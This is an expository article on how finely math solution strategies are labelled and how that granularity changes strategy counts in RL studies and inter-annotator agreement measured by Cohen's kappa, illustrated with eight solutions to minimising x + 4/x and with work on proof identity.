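# How the fineness of strategy labels changes agreement on whether two math solutions differ

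## Counting strategies and measuring agreement

A math problem often has several correct solutions, and a large language model (LLM) that attempts the same problem many times may find more than one. Researchers who study this variety group the correct solutions by strategy and count the groups. A strategy is the method a solution uses, not its wording or layout. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula share a strategy even if one shows more of the arithmetic, while a solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different one.

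The strategy count depends on granularity, which is how finely the labels divide the solutions. Separating solutions by every choice of substitution gives a higher count than separating only algebraic from geometric ones. Granularity also affects how often two annotators agree. No study appears to have had people, LLMs and automatic text comparison all label the same math solutions at several levels of granularity. The evidence comes from studies that each used a single level, with different math problems and annotators, so comparisons between levels are indirect.

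### Why researchers count strategies

Most of the interest comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several complete attempts (rollouts) at a problem. A program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful rollouts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the strategy used, so strategies that are already common in the rollouts receive most of the reinforcement, and rare ones receive little, even if they work.

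Models trained this way tend to use fewer strategies per problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on competition problems and had an LLM count the strategies in sets of 16 correct solutions. The average fell from 2.302 to 1.786 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.956 to 1.761 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a drop from 3.24 to 2.66 in a 14-billion-parameter model over 240 questions. Their questions included science and coding, and the largest drops came on coding, so the drop on mathematics alone was probably smaller. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new to the model, because 16 samples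 can miss a rare one.

Both studies relied on an LLM to decide which solutions belong together. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this by studying Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so no judgment is needed. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while the fraction of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 0.337 to 0.111. A model that learned by imitating worked solutions kept more than twice the coverage, so this narrowing is not inevitable.

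The measured drop in coverage on Countdown also depends on how finely the solutions are sorted. Zhou and Li also sorted them more coarsely, by the first arithmetic operation alone (plus, minus, times or divide). By this measure, coverage fell by 53% in the same run, compared with 67% for individual solutions. In a second run, with a different training algorithm, the coarse measure fell by 17% and the fine one by 43%. A reader who saw only the coarse figure from the second run would conclude that training had done little harm.

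Variety has uses outside training too. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, include it among five measures of proof quality, arguing that different proofs of one result offer different insights and are easier to adapt to related problems. They add that a less varied model is more reproducible, so a higher variety score is not always better. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, use strategy counts to compare training methods. For each problem, they pool the successful strategies from all the methods and measure what share of the pool each method found. Hu and colleagues use the count in the reward, giving more credit to correct solutions whose strategy is rare.

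### One problem solved eight ways

One example problem is to find the minimum of x + 4/x for x > 0. The answer is 4, at x = 2. Eight correct solutions follow.

- S1 uses the AM-GM inequality, by which the arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean: x + 4/x ≥ 2√(x · 4/x) = 4.
- S2 completes the square: x + 4/x = (√x − 2/√x)² + 4, and a square is never negative.
- S3 sets s = x + 4/x, which rearranges to x² − sx + 4 = 0. This equation must have a real root, so its discriminant s² − 16 cannot be negative. Since s is positive, s ≥ 4.
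- S4 sets y = 4/x and draws the curve xy = 4. The line x + y = s must meet the curve, and the lowest such line touches it at (2, 2), where s = 4.
- S5 differentiates: 1 − 4/x² = 0 gives x = 2, and the second derivative is positive.
- S6 substitutes x = 2eᵗ. The expression becomes 4 cosh t, and cosh t is never below 1.
- S7 substitutes x = 2 tan θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. The expression becomes 4/sin 2θ, and sin 2θ is never above 1.
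- S8 substitutes x = 2u and then differentiates 2u + 2/u, which gives u = 1 and the value 4.

The table shows three ways to group the solutions by strategy, each giving a different number of strategies. Each row is a partition, meaning that every solution is in exactly one group. Eight solutions make 28 pairs, and the last column counts the pairs that share a group.

| Level | Groups | Strategy count | Pairs in the same group |
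|---|---|---|---|
| Field | {S1, S2, S3, S6, S7}, {S4}, {S5, S8} | 3 | 11 |
| Decisive move | {S1, S2}, {S3, S4}, {S5, S8}, {S6, S7} | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | each solution alone | 8 | 0 |

Field-level labels identify the branch of mathematics, here algebra, geometry and calculus. Decisive-move labels identify the step that makes the problem solvable. S1 and S2 share this step because AM-GM for two numbers is equivalent to the statement that a square cannot be negative. S3 and S4 both require a real root to exist, since the line meets the curve exactly when the quadratic has one. S5 and S8 both set a derivative to zero, while S6 and S7 turn the expression into a function whose bound is well known. Execution-level labels describe how the solver carried out the move, so even S5 and S8, which differ only by a change of scale, count as two strategies.

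Two levels are nested when every fine group lies wholly inside one coarse group. The execution level is nested in both of the others because each of its groups contains only one solution. The decisive-move level is not nested in the field level, because S3 and S4 share a move but one is algebra and the other geometry. Merging the four decisive-move groups therefore cannot produce the three field groups, and an analyst who has only the decisive-move labels would have to go back to the solutions to get the field labels. Going from the decisive-move level to the field level changes eight pairs from different to same, and changes the pair S3 and S4 from same to different.

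### People, LLM judges and embedding clusters

Three kinds of annotator do this sorting. The first is people who read the solutions. Lee and colleagues, for instance, recruited 17 annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field and collected two independent answers on each item. Reading solutions takes time, and their set had only 80 items.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label solutions or group them by strategy. The judge in Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2, takes a problem and its correct solutions and returns a partition of the solutions. For longer lists, it groups batches of at most eight, then groups one representative from each resulting group, and every solution joins its representative's new group. Yeo and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Petrov and colleagues first use an LLM to summarise each solution, then use an LLM to group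 the summaries. This keeps notation and routine calculation out of the comparison, but it also partly fixes the granularity before grouping, because details left out of the summaries can no longer separate two solutions. If the summaries of S6 and S7 both read "substitute and use a known bound", the judge cannot distinguish the solutions at the execution level.

An embedding model makes it possible to compare solutions without reading them. It turns each solution into a vector, and the usual distance between two solutions with vectors a and b is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|). A clustering algorithm then groups the solutions, commonly by joining the closest ones first and continuing until the remaining groups are too far apart or few enough. This process involves many choices. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten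 Physics Solutions* (2026), for example, compared ways of transcribing the handwriting, embedding models, similarity measures and linkage rules (which define the distance between two groups from the distances between their members), and selected a number of clusters for each problem. It judged the clusters by whether their solutions had similar marks, not by whether they shared a strategy.

The same clustering step works with measures that don't use embeddings. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) counts distinct solutions by clustering them on chrF, a score for how many short character sequences two texts share, with a cut-off at a similarity of 60. The cut-off determines which solutions count as the same, as a definition of strategy would for a person. Neither this cut-off nor a threshold on cosine distance is tied to the field, decisive-move or execution level.

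### Two ways of asking the question

Annotators can assign a label to each solution, or they can look at two solutions and decide whether the strategy is the same.

Labels may come from a fixed list. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) match solutions to a library of 30 strategy templates, typically three to five per solution. Such labels describe a solution well but do not form a partition. S8, for example, would count under both substitution and differentiation, so the number of strategies in a set would no longer equal the number of groups. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), coders instead made up new labels for each problem. That fits the labels to the solutions at hand, but two coders may give one strategy different names, and someone has to align the names before measuring agreement. In a small hand evaluation on 20 competition problems,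 Hu and colleagues listed known human methods for each problem and then matched the model's correct rollouts to that list. A strategy missing from the list is not counted.

The pairwise format doesn't require annotators to name strategies. Lee and colleagues showed each annotator a problem with two correct solutions and asked them to choose "Same approach" or "Different approach" ("approach" is their word for strategy). The number of questions grows quickly if every pair is compared, from 28 for eight solutions to 120 for sixteen.

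Sorting solutions into groups determines whether any two count as the same, but pairwise judgments don't always produce consistent groups. Suppose an annotator says that S2 and S3 are the same because both are algebra on a quadratic, and that S3 and S4 are the same because both rest on a real root, but that S2 and S4 are different. Each answer is reasonable, but no grouping fits all three. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) addresses the same problem for rollouts, where two rollouts are similar if training on other rollouts affects them alike. It groups two rollouts only when both have exactly the same set of similar rollouts. This rule would put S2, S3 and S4 in three separate groups, while a rule that joins everything connected by a chain of "same" answers would put them all in one. The same answers can therefore give a count of three strategies or one,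 which is a reason to check how a study turned pairs into groups before interpreting its numbers.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is easy to read but flatters annotators when one answer is much more common than the other, since two people who both say "different" most of the time will often coincide without looking at the solutions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

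kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree by chance if each kept their own mix of answers but answered independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals expected agreement, and negative when it is lower.

Suppose that annotator A sorts the eight solutions by field and annotator B by decisive move, and that neither makes a mistake. A calls 11 of the 28 pairs the same and B calls 4 the same. They both say "same" on three pairs (S1 and S2, S5 and S8, S6 and S7) and both say "different" on 16, so raw agreement is 19/28, or 0.68. Expected agreement is the chance that both say "same" plus the chance that both say "different":

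(11/28)(4/28) + (17/28)(24/28) = 0.58

Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.24. The two annotators agree on about two pairs in three, but their kappa is not far above chance, even though both sorted every solution correctly by their own standard. Neither raw agreement nor kappa distinguishes careless annotators from careful ones who work at different levels of fineness. To separate the two cases, one has to check the instructions the annotators followed.

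The formula is the same for labels, with expected agreement summed over all the labels in use. Pairs have an advantage when the annotators are of different kinds. Embedding clusters lack the names that a person's groups have, but both kinds of grouping determine whether any two solutions count as different. Kappa computed over all the pairs from two partitions, as in the example, equals the adjusted Rand index, a standard score for comparing clusterings.

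## What counts as a different strategy at each level

Published definitions of a different strategy rarely specify how large a difference must be to count. The table applies four of these definitions to the eight solutions for the minimum of x + 4/x. None of the studies sorted these solutions, so the groups show how a literal reading of each definition would sort them.

| Two solutions share a strategy if they | Groups | Strategy count |
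|---|---|---|
| differ only below a "high level" | {S1, S2, S3, S6, S7}, {S4}, {S5, S8} | 3 |
| rest on the same decisive move | {S1, S2}, {S3, S4}, {S5, S8}, {S6, S7} | 4 |
| match the same templates in a fixed library | {S1}, {S2, S6, S7}, {S3}, {S4}, {S5}, {S8} | 6 |
| agree in tools, set-up and viewpoint | {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4}, {S5}, {S6}, {S7}, {S8} | 7 |

### One library for every problem

Liang and colleagues compared human and model solutions across 4,895 competition problems, so they needed labels with the same meaning on every problem, not labels invented separately for each one. Their 30 templates fall under five headings: algebra, number theory, geometry, combinatorics, and structural arguments such as induction or contradiction. Using these labels, they reported that human solutions rely more on auxiliary constructions and symmetry, and model solutions more on coordinates and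 algebraic manipulation.

The templates that Liang and colleagues call fine-grained vary a good deal in fineness. Geometry has ten templates, with separate ones for vectors and complex numbers. A single template called "inequality" covers bounding, convexity and all the classical inequalities, and "algebraic manipulation" covers substitution, expansion and rewriting by identities. S2, S6 and S7 would probably all receive these two labels, since each rewrites the expression and then bounds it, even though the decisive step in S2 is different from that in the other two.

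S5 fits the library poorly. The templates come from guidebooks to competition mathematics, which rarely requires calculus, and none covers differentiation. S5 would have to go into a catch-all template for general algebra. S8 would go there too, but would also count as algebraic manipulation because of its substitution. The library would therefore separate S5 from S8, which differ only by a change of scale, but group S2 with S6 and S7. The templates attached to a solution also have no order or weight, so they don't identify the step that made the problem solvable.

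### Labels made for each problem

*Beyond Accuracy* defines a strategy family as a set of solutions that share one decisive reasoning move, which determines the structure of the argument. The move may be an insight at the start or a late step that completes the proof. Coders built the families one problem at a time from solutions on Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post and discuss competition problems. They identified 217 families for 80 problems and did not assume that a label such as "casework" means the same thing on different problems.

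One of the problems concerns a child with two red cubes, three blue and four green, who builds towers eight cubes high. How many different towers are possible? The reference solutions form two families. The bijection family arranges all nine cubes and then removes the last one. Every tower comes from exactly one arrangement, because the tower determines which cube is missing, so the answer is 9!/(2! · 3! · 4!) = 1260. The casework family asks which colour is left over and adds up the cases:

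8!/(1! · 3! · 4!) + 8!/(2! · 2! · 4!) + 8!/(2! · 3! · 3!) = 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260

The coding notes also put complementary counting and generating functions in the casework family, the latter because a generating function encodes the same cases in algebra. A GPT-5.4 solution also received the casework label. It starts from all 3⁸ = 6561 ways of colouring eight positions and uses inclusion-exclusion to subtract those with too many cubes of some colour. That label is debatable, since the solution doesn't split into cases by which cube is left over. The library of Liang and colleagues has separate templates for bijection, case analysis and inclusion-exclusion, so labels made for a single problem can be coarser than labels made for all problems.

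The argument for merging generating functions with casework is that they are equivalent, but it is hard to say where such merging should stop. The decisive-move grouping of the eight solutions merges S1 with S2 for the same reason. But S6 relies on cosh t ≥ 1, which is AM-GM applied to eᵗ and e⁻ᵗ, and S7 relies on sin 2θ ≤ 1, which is AM-GM applied to sin²θ and cos²θ. The discriminant in S3 is also a square, because s² − 16 = (x − 4/x)². A coder who accepted all these equivalences would merge S1, S2, S3, S6 and S7, along with S4, which shares a move with S3. The two calculus solutions would form the only other group, so the count would fall from four to two.

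A decisive-move definition therefore needs a rule for which equivalences to ignore. *Beyond Accuracy* leaves this choice to the coders, who made it problem by problem and in a few cases revised the families after seeing what the models wrote. This is defensible, because whether two methods count as the same can depend on the problem, but another team could follow the same definition and get different families.

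### Any one of three differences

Lee and colleagues give annotators more to go on. Two solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, for example algebraic or geometric techniques;
- the structural definitions, for example an auxiliary function or a direct substitution;
- the representational viewpoint, for example coordinate or synthetic geometry (which reasons from the figure without coordinates).

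Because one difference is enough, two solutions share an approach only if they match in all three respects. The resulting partition is always at least as fine as the one any single respect would give. The example for tools is a field-level contrast, which sorts the eight solutions into the three field groups. Structural definitions then divide those groups further, because S3 introduces the variable s, S6 introduces t, S7 introduces θ and S8 introduces u, which leaves only S1 and S2 together.

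The definition thus mixes levels. S4 and S5 differ in their branch of mathematics, while S5 and S8 differ by a change of scale, but an annotator who reads the definition literally answers "Different approach" for both pairs. The answer does not record how the solutions differ, so nobody can later use it to count field-level differences. The word "meaningfully" is meant to exclude trivial differences such as the one between S5 and S8, but each annotator has to decide which differences are trivial.

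The LLM judge's prompt in the same study keeps the three respects but changes the examples, contrasting calculus with number theory, an explicit formula with a recurrence, and slope as a ratio with slope as an angle. It also includes rules for the judge to merge solutions when in doubt, ignore equivalent reformulations, and usually group two solutions if one sentence explains why both work. Lee and colleagues added such rules because their early prompts led to over-splitting, or putting solutions that share a strategy into separate groups. The human annotators' instructions have no rule for doubtful cases.

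These rules would move the judge towards the decisive-move level. The judge would group S5 with S8, and probably S6 with S7, since "substitute to get a function with a known bound" explains both. The rules conflict on S3 and S4. One sentence explains both solutions (the equation must have a real root), which favours merging them, but the prompt also requires separate groups when the viewpoint differs, and a discriminant and a tangent line are different viewpoints on almost any reading.

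### High-level differences

Hu and colleagues ask for a coarse grouping. In their mathematics prompt, they tell the judge to keep its criteria "strictly high-level" and to separate solutions only when their overarching strategies are completely distinct. Differences in sub-steps or implementation do not count. Followed literally, these instructions produce the field groups.

Their examples are finer than that. The high-level ideas they list are factorization, the quadratic formula and graphical interpretation. Factoring and the quadratic formula are both algebraic ways to find the roots of the same equation. A judge who separates them should also separate S1, which uses a standard inequality, from S3, which uses a discriminant, although both are algebra. The list of human methods for one geometry problem is even finer. One method combines the power of a point with the cosine law, another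 combines Ptolemy's theorem with a ratio of chords, and a third uses only trigonometry. In practice, "high-level" seems to mean something near the decisive-move level.

Under the mathematics prompt, the judge must also state its own classification criteria before grouping. The physics prompt includes a worked example, with one group each for energy methods, Newton's second law and Lagrangian mechanics, but the mathematics prompt has none. A judge could therefore classify by branch of mathematics on one problem and by key theorem on the next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a high-level strategy depends on the task. Varying the criteria matters little if counts are compared only within one problem, but it matters more if they are averaged over many.

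### Whether mathematics supplies a natural level

An accepted mathematical test for when two proofs are the same could settle how finely everyone should distinguish strategies. David Hilbert came close to asking for one. He drafted a 24th problem for his 1900 lecture on open problems, about criteria for the simplicity of proofs, but left it out. In his note on the problem, he added that anyone with two proofs of a theorem should keep working until they have derived each from the other, or until it is evident which different conditions and aids the proofs use. Hilbert mentioned simplicity again in 1917, but his school never took up the question.

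The two halves of Hilbert's instruction lead to different levels. The first half groups S1, S2, S3, S6 and S7 together, because a few lines of algebra turn each into the others. The second half would separate them, since one uses a named inequality, another a discriminant and another a hyperbolic function. In *The Problem of Proof Identity*, Straßburger links Hilbert's problem to the modern question of proof identity and argues that the lack of an answer is embarrassing for proof theory and for the formal verification of software. Elsewhere, Straßburger says the goal is to find a way of presenting proofs that removes "bureaucratic syntax" and treats two proofs as the same exactly when they use the same argument. This goal is clear, but it doesn't specify what makes two arguments the same.

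*Identity of proofs based on normalization and generality* (Došen, 2003) compares two precise proposals by logicians. One, by Dag Prawitz, is that two formal derivations represent the same proof if they reduce to the same normal form. Reduction removes detours, such as proving a general lemma only to apply it once. Suppose S1 first proves AM-GM for any a and b from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 and then applies it to x and 4/x. Putting x and 4/x directly into the lemma's proof removes the detour and gives (√x − 2/√x)² ≥ 0, which is S2. The criterion would therefore count S1 and S2 as the same proof, but it has no comparable way of turning S5 into S3.

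Joachim Lambek suggested that two derivations are the same proof if they still have the same premises and conclusions, apart from the names of variables, after their rules are generalised as far as possible. For example, p can be derived from "p and p" by taking either the left half or the right. The first derivation generalises to "p and q" implies p, and the second to "p and q" implies q, so they are different proofs.

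Došen reports that the two criteria agree only for limited fragments of logic. The normal-form criterion works well for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. It works badly for the classical logic of ordinary mathematics, where Došen finds the generality criterion more promising. Even if either criterion worked for all of logic, it would help little in counting strategies, because both compare formal derivations step by step. They ignore certain differences in presentation, and most of the differences they still count are at the execution level.

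The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has also discussed when two proofs are essentially the same, came closer to the decisive move with his idea of the width of a proof. *The width of a proof* (Hanna, 2014) explains width as the number of distinct ideas a person must keep in mind to follow or reconstruct the proof. Gowers observed that some problems are very hard until someone gives a hint, and that the hint may then be all a person has to remember, however long the written solution is. This suggests that two solutions share a strategy if the same hint leads to both, though Gowers did not offer it as a test of sameness. For example, the hint "For which s does x + 4/x = s have a solution?" leads to both S3 and S4, so they would count as the same strategy.

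But hints also vary in granularity. The hint "Substitute something that gives a familiar function" leads to both S6 and S7, while "put x = 2eᵗ" leads only to S6. Hanna raises a similar objection to width. Multiplying 47 by 52 in one's head as (50 − 3)(50 + 3) − 47 leaves fewer digits to remember but requires knowing the difference of two squares. Gowers gives no rule for weighing one such concept against several digits.

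Experts also disagree about when two proofs differ. *This proof which is not one* (2025) describes a long dispute over Greek geometric proofs rewritten in algebraic notation. It reports that mathematicians tend to regard the rewritten version as essentially the same proof, while historians tend to regard it as a different one. They would probably disagree in the same way about S3 and S4, which express one move in algebraic and geometric form.

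### Measuring how far apart two proofs are

Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. The study defines 19 measures of dissimilarity in six families and tries them on five formal proofs that no finite set contains all the primes:

- Euclid's proof multiplies the primes in the supposed complete list, adds 1 and takes the least prime factor of the result, which cannot be in the list.
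- A rewritten version first proves this as a lemma and then derives the theorem.
- A finer version of Euclid's proof spells out one step in more detail.
- Goldbach's proof uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on. No two of them share a prime factor, so a finite list of primes runs out.
- Furstenberg's proof defines a topology on the integers, in which arithmetic progressions are open sets. If there were finitely many primes, the set {−1, 1} would be open, but every non-empty open set in this topology is infinite.

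Nikolaou considers the rewritten and finer versions the same as Euclid's proof, Goldbach's proof similar to it, and Furstenberg's very dissimilar. The table gives each proof's similarity to Euclid's under five of the measures, with a maximum of 1.

| What the measure compares | Rewritten Euclid | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formal proofs as written | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| Their normal forms | 1.000 | 0.512 | 0.552 |
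| Links between the conclusion and the lemmas | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| The results each proof depends on | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.333 |
| The missing prime each proof finds | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Counting the edits needed to turn one written proof into another barely distinguishes a rewrite from a new argument. Reducing the proofs to normal form correctly treats the rewrite as the same proof as the original, but it places Furstenberg's proof closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is. The measure of links, a graded version of the generality criterion, ranks the proofs in the expected order.

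The measure of dependencies does too. It lists every result that each proof uses, directly or through other results, and divides the number of items the two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. One minus this fraction is the Jaccard distance. Euclid's proof has 13 items and Goldbach's has 17, with 9 in common, so their similarity is 9/21. Furstenberg's has 23 and shares 9 with Euclid's, which gives 9/27. Nikolaou suggests that intuition, like this measure, depends mainly on the concepts a proof uses.

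The last row covers the semantic measures, which compare what the proofs compute. Each proof can be run as a program that takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime not on the list. For 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs both return 211, which is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 + 1, while Goldbach's returns 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs returned the same prime for all 1,024 lists tested, so this measure puts Euclid's proof closer to Furstenberg's than to Goldbach's, the reverse of the intuitive order.

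That result depends on how the topological proof is turned into a program. The proof requires a large member of an arithmetic progression, and the program takes the first suitable one. When Nikolaou made it take the next one, the similarity between Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs fell from 1 to 0. The first suitable member is the natural choice, and other mathematicians had already described Furstenberg's argument as Euclid's in disguise. Still, the change shows how much an execution-level detail can affect a measure meant to be independent of presentation.

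### The replication in Lean

The five proofs were written by hand for a small system built for the study, so Nikolaou repeated the work in Lean, a widely used program for checking formal proofs, using its main library, Mathlib. The replication applied 18 measures to 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of the primes, the irrationality of √2, and the formula for the sum of the first n integers. The dependency measure again put the proofs in the intuitive order on every theorem, with average similarities to the base proof of 1.00 for "same" proofs, 0.66 for "similar" and 0.45 for "dissimilar". Four other measures also produced the full order.

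The normal-form criterion did worse in this more realistic setting. None of the three "same" pairs had equal normal forms, because Lean's automated proof steps generate different formal terms for differently written versions of one argument. Lean's built-in notion of identity has the opposite defect because it treats all proofs of a theorem as equal. Nikolaou could not extract missing primes from the Lean proofs, so the evidence for the reversal by semantic measures comes only from the five hand-written proofs.

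Granularity also affects comparisons based on dependencies. The finer version of Euclid's proof was further from the original than Goldbach's proof was, because one of its extra steps used a different part of Mathlib. A short proof that cites Mathlib's own Euclid-style theorem had a similarity of 0.66 to Euclid's proof, compared with 0.88 for Goldbach's, even though the cited theorem contains Euclid's argument. Dependencies can also link proofs that appear independent. One proof of the infinitude of the primes shows that the sum of 1/p over all primes p diverges, but in Mathlib that result relies, through a technical lemma, on the infinitude of the primes, which Mathlib proves by Euclid's method. Nikolaou calls granularity the hard problem for proof distance, and suggests either a standard library or a measure that treats a lemma and its proof as interchangeable.

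Two other projects use dependencies to look for novelty, and both have to decide which dependencies matter. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) measures the Jaccard distance between the sets of results that two Lean proofs cite. It first discards Lean's basic technical lemmas, because any two proofs would share them and so look alike. The experiments on real papers never used this distance because they formalised only theorem statements.

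Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, scores how unexpected a single proof's dependencies are, given what earlier proofs of similar statements used. The score is the sum of −w log q over the proof's dependency families, where q is the estimated probability of a family and w is its weight. Somani considers individual lemma names too specific and high-level proof commands too vague. Each dependency therefore receives the finest label that occurs at least five times in the earlier library, and a rare lemma takes the label of the section or area that contains it. Label frequency thus determines the granularity, so no one has to define a level. Three topologists judged which proof in each of 76 pairs took the less standard route, and the score agreed with their majority on 53 pairs. However, two proofs can both take unusual routes and still use the same decisive move.

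### A profile across levels

Nikolaou concludes that no single distance is adequate and proposes a profile instead. The profile would give the finest level at which two proofs coincide: the same formal term, normal form, cited results, computed content or mathematical area, or only the same theorem. It would also include a distance within that level and a few separate measurements, such as the distance between the areas of mathematics involved. Unlike a single number, the profile would show that Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs compute the same thing with very different concepts, while Euclid's and Goldbach's compute different things with related concepts.

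A profile also suits strategy labels, but nesting its levels has a drawback. Nikolaou nests them by counting two proofs that match at a fine level as matching at every coarser one, and by grouping proofs linked by a chain of matches. Doing this with the eight solutions would put S3 and S4, which share a decisive move, in one group at the field level. S3 is already grouped there with the other algebraic solutions, so algebra and geometry would merge, and the number of fields would drop from three to two. Keeping the field and decisive-move labels as separate entries, with neither nested in the other, avoids this problem.

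The claim that dependency measures match intuition also needs care, because the intuition is Nikolaou's own. Nikolaou stipulated the roles "same", "similar" and "dissimilar", and the classical examples make those choices plausible but don't test them. Nikolaou has prepared a survey in which mathematicians would rate all 51 pairs of proofs of the same theorem from 1 (the same proof) to 7 (completely different), and leaves collecting the ratings as the next step. The ratings could also show whether experts judge sameness on one scale or on several.

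## Why merging labels can raise or lower agreement

Merging two labels never lowers raw agreement. Annotators who gave a solution the same label before the merge still do so afterwards, and some disagreements may become agreements. But merging also makes it easier to agree by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can rise or fall.

Suppose two annotators label each of 100 solutions to the minimum problem as "square", "discriminant" or "tangent line", the methods used in S2, S3 and S4. The numbers are invented.

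| | B: square | B: discriminant | B: tangent line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: square | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A: discriminant | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: tangent line | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

There are two ways to merge these labels. One is to merge discriminant with tangent line, because the decisive move in both is to require that a real root exist. The other is to merge square with discriminant, because both are algebraic, which leaves tangent line as the geometric label.

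| Labels | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, discriminant, tangent line | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Square, real root | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Algebraic, geometric | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The coarser field labels are less reliable than the three original labels because the annotators never confused square with discriminant. Merging those two labels therefore removes no disagreements, and the annotators still disagree on whether 20 solutions are algebraic or geometric. Raw agreement stays at 0.80, while the agreement expected by chance rises from 0.34 to 0.58.

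Many studies describe kappa with the verbal scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On that scale 0.52 is "moderate", 0.70 is "substantial" and 1.00 is "almost perfect", so the same annotations could get any of these descriptions depending on how the labels are merged. Landis and Koch called their divisions clearly arbitrary.

### Which mergers raise kappa

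The formula for kappa can be rearranged as a ratio of disagreements, with pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for expected agreement:

1 − kappa = (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Merging labels i and j takes the observed confusions between them out of the numerator and the expected confusions out of the denominator. Kappa rises if this lowers the ratio, which happens when the part removed has a higher ratio than the whole. Schouten published this condition in 1986. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of solutions that A labels i and B labels j, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares that A and B each label i. The merger raises kappa exactly when

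(pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ) / (aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ) > (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Merging lowers kappa when the inequality is reversed. In the example, the right side is 0.20/0.66, or 0.30. The left side is 0.20/0.18, or 1.11, for merging discriminant with tangent line, and 0 for merging square with discriminant.

Merging the two labels that annotators confuse most often can lower kappa. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) uses data on 200 couples in which each parent chose which of three personality types best described their oldest child. With all three types, kappa was 0.492. One parent chose type 1 and the other type 2 for 12% of the children, more than for any other pair of types, but both types were common, and chance alone would produce 33%. Merging them lowered kappa to 0.308. Parents split between types 2 and 3 for only 8% of the children, close to the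 9% expected by chance, and merging those types raised kappa to 0.560.

Warrens proved that with three or more labels, there is nearly always one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. The theorem assumes that at least two of the table's disagreement cells are non-zero and differ from each other. The proof uses the fact that the right side of Schouten's condition is the average of the left side over all pairs of labels, weighted by each pair's expected confusion. If one pair is above the average, another must be below it.

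The assumption needs a small correction, because the proof requires the ratio to differ between pairs of labels. Warrens (2014), in *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values*, gives a table of 50 items whose non-zero disagreement cells are 2, 4, 4 and 2. It meets the assumption as worded, but the ratio is 0.397 for every pair of labels, so kappa stays at 0.603 whichever labels one merges. The 100-solution table fails the assumption because its only non-zero disagreement cells are both 10, yet merging labels can still raise or lower its kappa. Kappa also stays constant, at 1, when agreement is perfect, because every ratio is then zero.

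The original kappa is also a weighted average of the kappas after each possible merger of two labels, as Warrens showed in *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average* (2011). The weights are one minus expected agreement. The 100-solution table has three possible mergers, the third being square with tangent line, which also gives 0.524:

(0.48 × 1.00 + 0.42 × 0.524 + 0.42 × 0.524) / (0.48 + 0.42 + 0.42) = 0.70

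Warrens recommends reporting a kappa for each label against all the others combined, alongside the overall kappa. Here, kappa is 1.00 for square and 0.52 for each of the other two labels, so all the disagreement is between those two, which the overall kappa of 0.70 doesn't show.

Merging labels can also raise or lower kappa when there are more than two annotators. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) gives an example in which three pathologists sort 118 slides into five categories. One series of mergers raises their kappa from 0.413 to 0.468 and then 0.573, while another lowers it to 0.402 and then 0.367. These kappas measure agreement between pairs of pathologists. With a stricter kappa that requires all three to agree, one further merger raises the value slightly, from 0.432 to 0.441, although it lowers the pairwise kappa from 0.468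 to 0.440. Readers therefore can't predict the kappa for coarser labels from the kappa for finer ones unless the study also publishes which labels its annotators confused.

### Same-or-different judgments

When annotators make their own groups, kappa over pairs of solutions depends on four counts. Let a be the number of pairs that both annotators join, b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second joins, and d the number that both separate. Kappa on these four counts is

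kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

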